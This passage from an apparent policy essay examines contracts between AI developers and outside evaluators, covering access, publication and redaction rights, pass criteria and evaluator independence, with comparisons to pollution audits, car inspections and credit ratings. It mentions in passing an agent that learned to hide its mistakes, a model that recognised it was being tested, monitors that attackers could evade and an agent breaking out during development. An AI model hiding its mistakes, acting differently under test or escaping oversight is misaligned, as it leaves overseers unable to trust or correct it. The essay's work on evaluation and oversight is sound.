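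The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. All three had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, according to thezvi. Balesni later described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that same week. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge and getting no good answer.

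Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator what it needs. The public evidence doesn't show how serious any breach was. Either way, someone on Apollo's approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving contact with an evaluator, and may answer questions more cautiously. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

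A contract can reduce this fear by stating which subjects employees may discuss, promising that honest answers on those subjects will not count as a breach of confidentiality, and letting the evaluator choose some of the people it interviews. The developer would have to send these terms to its staff, because employees will not be reassured by protections they haven't read.

### Protections for the evaluator

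An evaluator can write its minimum access into the contract. For the office agent, this might be the checkpoint named in Annex A, its unedited reasoning traces, 20 working days from the first successful login, and a random sample of internal records drawn by the evaluator. Days when the system is down should not count toward the 20. The contract also has to state what happens if the developer provides less. If a shortfall voids the result, the developer cannot gain a pass by withholding access.

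Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute over a request goes first to a contact at OpenAI and can then go to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. All of these people are within OpenAI's own governance, though the committee does not run the company day to day. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

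Some facts are beyond any test the evaluator can run, and for these it can ask the developer for written assurances, as METR did with its checklist for GPT-5. A checklist for the office agent might ask the developer to confirm the following:

- Nobody trained the checkpoint on tasks from the evaluator's pool.
- Training did not penalise the agent for what it wrote in its reasoning.
- No internal test found a rate of prohibited actions above 1%.
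- The developer knows of no harness that would make the agent much more capable.

Each statement is specific enough that a leaked document or a former employee could later prove it false, which gives the developer a reason to answer carefully. A vague assurance that it has "shared all relevant information" would be much harder to disprove. But the evaluator still has to take the answers on trust at the time, and the person who signs may not know what another team did. The contract can require the developer to state who checked each answer and how, and to correct any answer it later learns was false.

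The evaluator also needs the right to state what it could not test. Apollo secured OpenAI's agreement that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and regards this as an essential part of the pilot. Such a statement is most useful when it goes claim by claim, for example "we did not assess claim 3, because we had no records of internal use". If the evaluator writes only that "access was limited", readers have to guess which conclusions are affected.

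Finally, the evaluator can refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo tested a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide any formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo stopped and asked that nobody treat its testing as evidence either way.

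Apollo could instead have written, accurately, that it found no evidence of serious misalignment. Many readers would have taken this as good news about the model, even though the tests were too weak to show whether it was seriously misaligned. Apollo's refusal did not delay the model's release, but it kept Anthropic from presenting the preliminary tests as evidence that the model was safe.

An evaluator can more easily decline to give a verdict if the contract allows it, because it then doesn't have to defend the decision to an annoyed client in the week of a launch. The specimen clause already treats a result as void if the agent refuses too often. It could also allow the evaluator to give no verdict if it gets less than the minimum access or judges that the agent's awareness of the test has made the results uninformative. If the developer then told customers that the agent had undergone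 outside testing, it would also have to say that the evaluator had reached no conclusion.

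## Who may publish the results

If the office agent fails its test and the contract lets the developer keep the report private, only the developer and the evaluator find out. The evaluator would have to break the contract to warn the clients whose data the agent might leak.

Suppose 100 agents take the test in the specimen clause. Half are sound, with a true rate of prohibited trials of 0.2%, and half are unsound, with a rate just above 1%. About 47 sound agents and one or two unsound ones pass, for a total of about 49 passes and 51 fails. If developers may withhold the fails, the public sees only the passes. A published pass is still good evidence that an agent is sound, because nearly all the passes belong to sound agents.

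Hiding the fails harms anyone considering one of the other 51 agents. Suppose another 200 agents were never tested, and half of them are unsound. If every result is public, a client knows that a failed agent is about 95% likely to be unsound. If the fails are hidden, the client sees 251 agents without a result, of which 59% are unsound, and cannot tell which of them failed and which were never tested.

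While testing is voluntary, a developer that is hiding a failed test can say it hasn't had time to take one yet, so clients can't reliably treat silence as a bad sign. They could if every developer had to take the test.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They show who owns the results, what counts as confidential and who must approve publication.

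The evaluator either keeps the right to use its work for research and teaching, or OpenAI licenses that right back to it. OpenAI presumably owns the work under some agreements, since otherwise it would have nothing to license. In both cases the use must be non-commercial, so an evaluator could not, for example, sell its findings to insurers.

The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A version counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date the evaluator wants to publish. If the office agent fails under such a contract, and its developer trains it further and releases the new version, the failing result stays confidential because the version that failed was never released.

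Another excerpt makes all of the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not tell readers what it had agreed to.

Before publishing anything, the evaluator must submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. The excerpts set no deadline for an answer and list no grounds for refusal. In the accompanying post, OpenAI describes the review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those purposes.

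One excerpt is less strict and may come from a different agreement, since it uses other names for the parties. It ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts research results from models that the public can already use. It also allows disclosures required by a law or court, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The two-year limit will not help most customers, who will have moved on to newer models by then. The exemption for public models is more useful, because an evaluator can repeat a test after release through an ordinary account, although it may not have access to the model's raw reasoning or the version without safeguards.

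The excerpts contain no pass criterion and do not require anyone to publish a result. The full agreements may add deadlines or narrower grounds for refusal. But under the published clauses, OpenAI could refuse to approve a report of a failing result without giving a reason.

In the known cases, OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly. It names reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after its review. METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report from its GPT-5 report, and that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. However, OpenAI approved all of these reports, and a list of published reports would not include any that it had blocked.

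### What companies told a survey

In a July 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about a released model if they tested it independently, but needed approval to publish results from testing before release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI's system cards carry excerpts that it and the evaluator agree on or write together, and OpenAI has the final say on the content. It also sometimes writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings and shows it to the evaluator first.

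Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked four of the options, including one promising to publish an independently written report without redactions and another promising to publish it after possible redactions. The two promises could apply to different evaluators, but Zhipu declined to name any, and it said only that it intended to share the model. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

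Neither OpenAI nor Zhipu ticked the survey option "Findings remain internal". That is mildly reassuring, but the survey covered which arrangements applied, not how many reports the companies had held back.

### The terms of 2026

Developers gave up some control over publication during 2026, though not in every engagement.

| Engagement | Could the developer stop publication? | What it could remove | What the evaluator could say about the removals |
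|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March | Not the public report, but any company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing on their own authority |
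| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, August–October | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Whether METR thought them justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Not the conclusions | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |

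In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report from the approved information. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits after their comments.

Because any company could withdraw without being mentioned, readers cannot tell whether the pilot began with four companies or five. METR also left out some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes held back unflattering claims as well. Together, these choices probably made the report gentler than the terms required. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that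 evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

METR opens its reports with a short statement on redactions. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face breach, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. Readers can't see a change of emphasis as they can a blacked-out line. A one-word verdict under a fixed criterion leaves less room for such changes.

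The same two non-profits accepted tighter terms for a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. CNA reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they could in some earlier work, and they said they expected more transparency in future. The pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. That limit is reasonable for a security test, because a full report could show attackers how to avoid the monitors, but it does not explain why the evaluators could not say that there were redactions.

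### The argument over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

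Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether there were major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had meanwhile signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings.

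Anthropic then set out three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact material, and they may challenge the redactions in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the material that Anthropic may redact.

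These are good terms for METR. The lowest tier is more worrying, because Anthropic decides who moves up. SecureBio is in that tier now, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more rights afterwards. Such an evaluator has a reason to write a first report that Anthropic will like. Anthropic could weaken that reason by stating in advance the criteria for moving up, such as a record of protecting confidential material, and by excluding the findings from those criteria.

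### The acceleration report

A right to publish conclusions is less useful without a right to publish the evidence, as METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic shows. According to thezvi, METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR could still publish its overall estimate of the acceleration, but that the redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates.

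METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This reliance matters more than usual here because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and another expert might have read the same data differently.

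The narrow redaction categories that Anthropic announced in October did not govern this report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from the new programme for embedded evaluators and had begun well before it. So the same evaluator worked at Anthropic that autumn under two sets of publication terms. Readers therefore need the terms printed in each report, since a company's general policy may not apply to it.

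An evaluator that sees an unredacted document can at least warn readers when the public version is misleading. KSL reported that METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic had already given METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 sabotage report.

thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of getting the report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would get the evidence to lawmakers without necessarily publishing it, though it depends on Congress being interested.

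### Apollo's terms

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one about what training rewarded and the other about tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. In the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo explains that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, even evidence behind Apollo's main conclusions. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions and their ability to judge them.

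The terms for conversations with staff are different. Apollo can publish information from them only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning OpenAI signs a statement that the information is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If Apollo has no logs, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the shutdown. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

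This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a report should not rest on gossip. But a request for attestation may reveal who spoke to Apollo, especially if only three people knew about the monitor. After the dismissals in October, fear of being identified could make staff more guarded. Apollo could reduce the risk by requesting attestations in batches and wording them so that any of several people could have been the source.

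thezvi adds that Transluce will not be able to share its results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. As with the definition of unreleased models in the 2025 excerpts, a bad result stays private if the model does. For dangers that arise during internal use, such as an agent breaking out during development, results about these models may matter most.

### Why developers want to review reports

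The most common reason for giving a developer a say over the report is to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported that developers fear outsiders who work inside one company will take what they learn to a rival. The companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. These measures would reduce leaks without giving the developer any say over the report, so they would protect independence better than a right of approval, although constant supervision may make it awkward for evaluators to speak to staff.

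McCandlish gave a reason for redaction beyond commercial interest. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help other developers go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off. The argument is plausible, but it also favours the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

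Security is the strongest reason to withhold some details, since a report may describe a flaw that attackers could use before the developer fixes it. Developers also have to trust the evaluator's security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

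Developers also want to correct mistakes, and they often can, because they know their systems better than outside evaluators do. That is a good reason to let them comment on a draft, but not to let them block it. METR's pilot got its corrections through a one-week notice, without giving developers a right of approval.

The most difficult disputes are over facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of risk. For example, how a company trains its models is valuable to rivals, but it may also explain why an agent learned to hide its mistakes. No list of categories will settle every such case, so a contract needs a way to resolve the rest.

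Publishing a verdict raises few of these problems. If the criterion is already public, a rival who reads that the agent failed learns almost nothing about how it works. A fail may embarrass the developer, and a fail on a test of safeguards may attract attackers, but a short delay in publication can address the risk of attack.

### Clauses that protect the verdict

The following clauses could go with the specimen criterion for the office agent. The time limits are illustrative.

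| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Within 30 days of the last trial, the evaluator publishes "pass", "fail", "void" or "no verdict" on the register, with the numbers of trials and prohibited trials. The developer consents to this now and cannot withdraw its consent. The clause applies even if the developer never releases the version tested. |
| Unreleased systems | The entry may use a code name until release, or for six months if that is sooner. |
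| Comments | The developer has ten working days to comment on the draft report. If it does not reply, the evaluator may publish. The evaluator decides which corrections to accept and prints any rejected ones that the developer wants readers to see. |
| Redactions | The developer may remove only customer data, legally privileged material, technical trade secrets and instructions for causing harm. It may not remove the verdict, the criterion or the limits of the evaluator's access. |
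| Marking | The evaluator marks each gap where it occurs, gives the category and the kind of evidence removed, and states which conclusions depend on it. It may say that it disagrees. |
| Disputes | A reviewer whom both parties named before testing reads the disputed passage in confidence and decides within five working days. |
| Security flaws | Details that would help an attacker wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, or for 90 days if that is sooner. The verdict waits no longer than the 30 days above. |
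| Withdrawal | If either party ends the work early, the evaluator publishes a notice within five working days. It states who ended the work, when, how many trials had finished and how many were prohibited. If there were already five prohibited trials, the verdict is a fail. |
| Publicity | The developer may mention the evaluation in public only together with the verdict. |

The most important part of the clause is that the developer consents to publication before the first trial, and the evaluator does not have to ask again. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the developer decides after seeing the results, when it knows exactly how much publication will harm it. The clause also applies to versions that the developer never releases, so the developer cannot hide a fail by training the agent a little more.

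A marked redaction might read: "Two paragraphs containing a trade secret have been removed. They gave figures on how often training rewarded the agent for deleting files. We relied on these figures to explain the file deletions, but not to reach our verdict." Readers would then know which part of the report they have to take on trust. Sometimes even the description will reveal too much, as METR found at Anthropic. The reviewer could then approve a vaguer description.

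The withdrawal notice has to include the count because the developer may be able to follow the test on its own servers. Suppose it sees four prohibited trials among the first 310 and withdraws before a fifth. The notice would then report a measured rate of 1.3%, which is not a formal fail but which readers would rightly find discouraging. Without the count, readers might assume the work ended because of a scheduling problem.

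Apollo Research's public list of engagements already includes its refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6. A register could record such outcomes for every engagement, including those in which no trial ran.

Developers will object that compulsory publication punishes some of them for bad luck. In the example of 100 agents, two or three of the 51 fails belong to sound agents. Publishing the number of prohibited trials helps a little, because readers can distinguish an agent that failed with five from one that failed with fifty. The developer can also retake the test under the rules for retries. The clauses may also deter developers that doubt their agents, which would leave clients with fewer results, both passes and fails. That is a real drawback, but a developer that does not take the test cannot advertise that outsiders tested its agent.

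Getting anyone to enforce the clauses is harder. Clients are not parties to the contract, and an evaluator that hopes for more work may not want to sue over a late report. The register can help by listing each verdict's due date and marking the engagement overdue if that date passes without an entry. A client would then know that the developer had agreed to a test and could ask what happened to the result.

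## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the specimen clause, a fifth prohibited trial turns a pass into a fail, so an evaluator that hopes the developer will hire it again may not want to record one. The clause fixes the 1% limit and the arithmetic, but people still have to run the trials, read the transcripts and settle doubtful cases, and the developer usually chooses those people. Studies of pollution audits, car inspections and credit ratings show what can happen when the tested party hires the tester and the standard is a number.

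### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants that have numerical legal limits. The rules require audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to bar an auditor who files false reports.

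Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new arrangement, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
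2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the roughly 40,000 that a proper audit of a textile plant cost.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

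The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, which is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The colleges found that only 41% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

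The new arrangement cut that figure to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements in the same year also reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so other plants had less to fear from an honest report.

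Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but this is a comparison over time, not between randomized groups. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

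### Car inspections in New York

New York State has private garages test car emissions and sets the fee. Between 2007 and 2010, garages earned about $27 per test around New York City and $11 elsewhere, whether the car passed or failed. But motorists choose the garage, and most garages also sell repairs, which can bring in over $2,000 a year from one car. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

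Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities. After adjusting for area and each car's model, age and mileage, they found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars fail, so this difference is equivalent to more than one in every hundred fails. They estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

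Facilities that tested only their own fleets did not pass more cars when other facilities were nearby, presumably because they had no customers to lose. Recently opened facilities, which badly needed customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones did.

For anyone writing a pass criterion, the most useful comparison is between older and newer cars. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one unset, which made it harder to pass by erasing the codes. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Garages had much the same reason to please both groups of owners,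 so the stricter procedure probably explains the difference.

Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, and garages don't choose their locations at random, so they can't prove that competition caused the extra passes. The state was also enforcing its rules, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspection stations and revoked 66 licences.

In another study of car emissions, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a pattern like Gujarat's, with the number of results dropping abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

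### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a bundle of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice is the safest and can earn the highest rating, AAA. The bank pays a credit rating agency to decide how much of the bundle qualifies for AAA. The agency's computer model estimates how often the loans will default, and a published standard sets the default risk allowed for each rating.

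Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it issued for 916 CDOs. The agency frequently made the AAA slice larger than the model's results supported. In their 2009 working paper of the same title, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the share of the CDO rated AAA. For the fifth of CDOs with the worst model results, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's ratings. The agency made almost no adjustment to the fifth with the best results.

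An adjustment can be legitimate if the analyst knows something that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked several possible reasons, including the experience of the CDO's manager and any insurance against losses, but these did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, which is the opposite of what should happen if the adjustments reflected good judgement.

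The agency also departed from its published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its AA standard, the next grade down. Allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

This doesn't prove that the agency inflated ratings to win business. The president of S&P, one of the big agencies, told Congress in 2008 that federal investigators had found no evidence that S&P had lowered its standards to please issuers. But the agency did face commercial pressure, because banks could run its software before asking for a rating, and a bank that disliked the result could pay a small fee and use another agency's rating.

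Two further studies make the commercial explanation more likely. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency, and found that the one issuing new ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one monitoring existing ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

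### What a number can and cannot prevent

Auditors in Gujarat misreported the measurement, garages in New York could tamper with the car before measuring it, and the rating agency departed from its model's result. The criterion was a number in each case, but someone who wanted to keep a client still had enough discretion to evade it.

The evidence is strongest for Gujarat, because Duflo and colleagues assigned the plants at random. The New York evidence shows that a fee that doesn't depend on the result is not enough to make testers independent if a pass brings them future business. It also suggests that a tighter procedure can help even when the incentives stay bad. The ratings show how generous testers can be when they are allowed to overrule the calculation.

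In all three cases, fixed numbers still let outsiders detect the problem. The colleges could measure the same chimney again, and Griffin and Tang could compare a rating with the model's output. If the auditors had written only that a plant's emissions were "acceptable", nobody could have shown that 29% of the readings were false.

AI evaluators seem much less likely to invent results outright. Frontier evaluators are few and well known, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about the technology. A developer that hosts the model may also have its own copy of every trial. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, but add that recent American history shows concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

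Lenient scoring of doubtful trials is a more realistic danger than dishonesty, because a few such trials can decide the verdict. A strict evaluator and a lenient one may both be sincere, but a developer that knows their habits can hire the lenient one without anyone lying or feeling pressure.

Developers also have more power over evaluators than Gujarat's factories have over auditors. A factory must submit an audit every year or risk closure, although about 30% of the plants in the study did not file one in each year. In most AI engagements, the developer can choose not to be evaluated. There are also so few frontier developers that an evaluator that loses one as a client loses a large part of its possible work.

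AI evaluation has no equivalent of the colleges' repeat measurements, so nobody knows how often evaluators slant their results. The three studies are good reasons to look for the problem in AI, but we can't use their percentages to estimate its size there.

### How AI evaluators are paid

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. METR's website summary of this rule does not mention investors in those companies, who also stand to lose from an unfavourable report. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

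METR accepts a large number of free tokens from developers, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The specimen clause allows 1,000 trials of up to 5 million tokens each, so at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one test could cost $50,000. It makes sense for a developer to cover the cost of testing its own model. Free tokens for unrelated research are more like a donation, and an evaluator may come to rely on them.

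OpenAI offers assessors direct fees and subsidised use of its models, whatever the result. It says this is because the field needs stable funding. Paying the same for any result removes the most obvious incentive to give a favourable one, but New York's garages also earned the same fee for a pass as for a fail. An assessor that wants to test the next model still has a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

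Apollo Research asks to be paid the market rate. Its 2025 document, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, rules out fees that depend on the outcome of an evaluation, and any grant or investment from a company that Apollo tests or expects to test. Without the second rule, a company could reward a favorable report with a research grant.

Apollo defends charging by arguing that evaluation should grow into an established industry with fair pay, at least until better mechanisms exist. The Gujarat study gives this some support, because auditors there often charged less than the measurements cost and apparently skipped some of them. An AI evaluator that charges too little may likewise save money by having fewer people read transcripts. Donations can avoid this problem, as METR shows, but they may not be enough to fund dozens of evaluators testing every major release.

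Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work inside Anthropic, but favours pooled or government funding later. A big consulting firm can have other commercial ties to a developer, since such firms also earn money by helping clients adopt AI products. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law restricted which other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have to cover partnerships and resale agreements with the developer.

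Readers can't tell from any of these arrangements how much an evaluator depends on a particular client. An evaluator might have to dismiss staff if it lost a developer that provides 50% of its income, but losing one that provides 5% would be a nuisance. In each report, the evaluator could publish the percentage of its income that comes from the client, counting free tokens at their market value.

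### Shares, jobs and access

A researcher who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. If the shares are worth $2 million and a failed test would lower their price by 5%, the researcher would lose $100,000, which could be more than several months' salary at an evaluator. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This is a good rule, but it relies on staff declaring what they own, including shares they cannot yet sell and shares held by a spouse.

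Job moves between evaluators and developers are harder to deal with. Developers want the same skills as non-profits and usually pay more. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer next year has an incentive to seem reasonable to that developer's managers. People who move the other way may find it awkward to criticise former colleagues, though they also know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions. In such a small field, banning all movement for a year could leave evaluators short of experts. A narrower rule could keep former developer employees off evaluations of their old company for a year, and bar the evaluator's lead investigator from joining the developer for a year after the report.

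Access may matter more than money to an evaluator like METR. In the older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had no formal access commitments from developers, although it thought evaluators needed them. By 2026 it had written agreements with four companies for its pilot, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped structure and negotiate them. But when such an agreement ends, the evaluator has to ask for access again. METR has admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims to keep good relations, so this kind of dependence can affect even an organisation that takes no fees.

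A developer could weaken this dependence by committing to several engagements at once. If the contract guarantees an evaluator access to the next four major models, the evaluator can report harshly on the first without losing access to the other three. It would still worry about renewal as the fourth test approached. Staggering contracts with several evaluators would at least keep them from all worrying about renewal at the same time.

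### Independence rules and assurance levels

AEF-1, the standard that asks for 20 or more working days, also sets conditions for an evaluator's independence. Shared conditions help evaluators negotiate, because a developer can't easily play them off against each other if they all insist on the same terms. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

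Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to use standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for favourable ones. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the paper's co-authors are employed by evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if the proposals succeeded, although several proposals would also restrict those evaluators.

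The same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on information from the company and examines the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels it can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

| Level | What it involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
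| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this would help readers who can't judge an evaluator's methods. An AAL-1 pass would show that the office agent met the criterion, assuming the developer supplied the right model and answered questions honestly. An AAL-4 pass would not depend on those assumptions.

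The assurance levels measure how well an auditor can guard against a dishonest developer. They are a much weaker measure of whether the auditor has a reason to be lenient, which Brundage and colleagues treat under a separate principle. An evaluator with deep access and a large contract could reach AAL-2 and still count doubtful trials in the developer's favor. A report should therefore state both the assurance level and the evaluator's financial ties.

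### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

With a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and an administrator pays the evaluators from it. If five developers have a total of 40 tests a year at $300,000 each, the total cost is $12 million a year, an average of $2.4 million per developer. Contributions should depend on revenue or some other measure of size, because a fee for each test would let developers save money by testing less.

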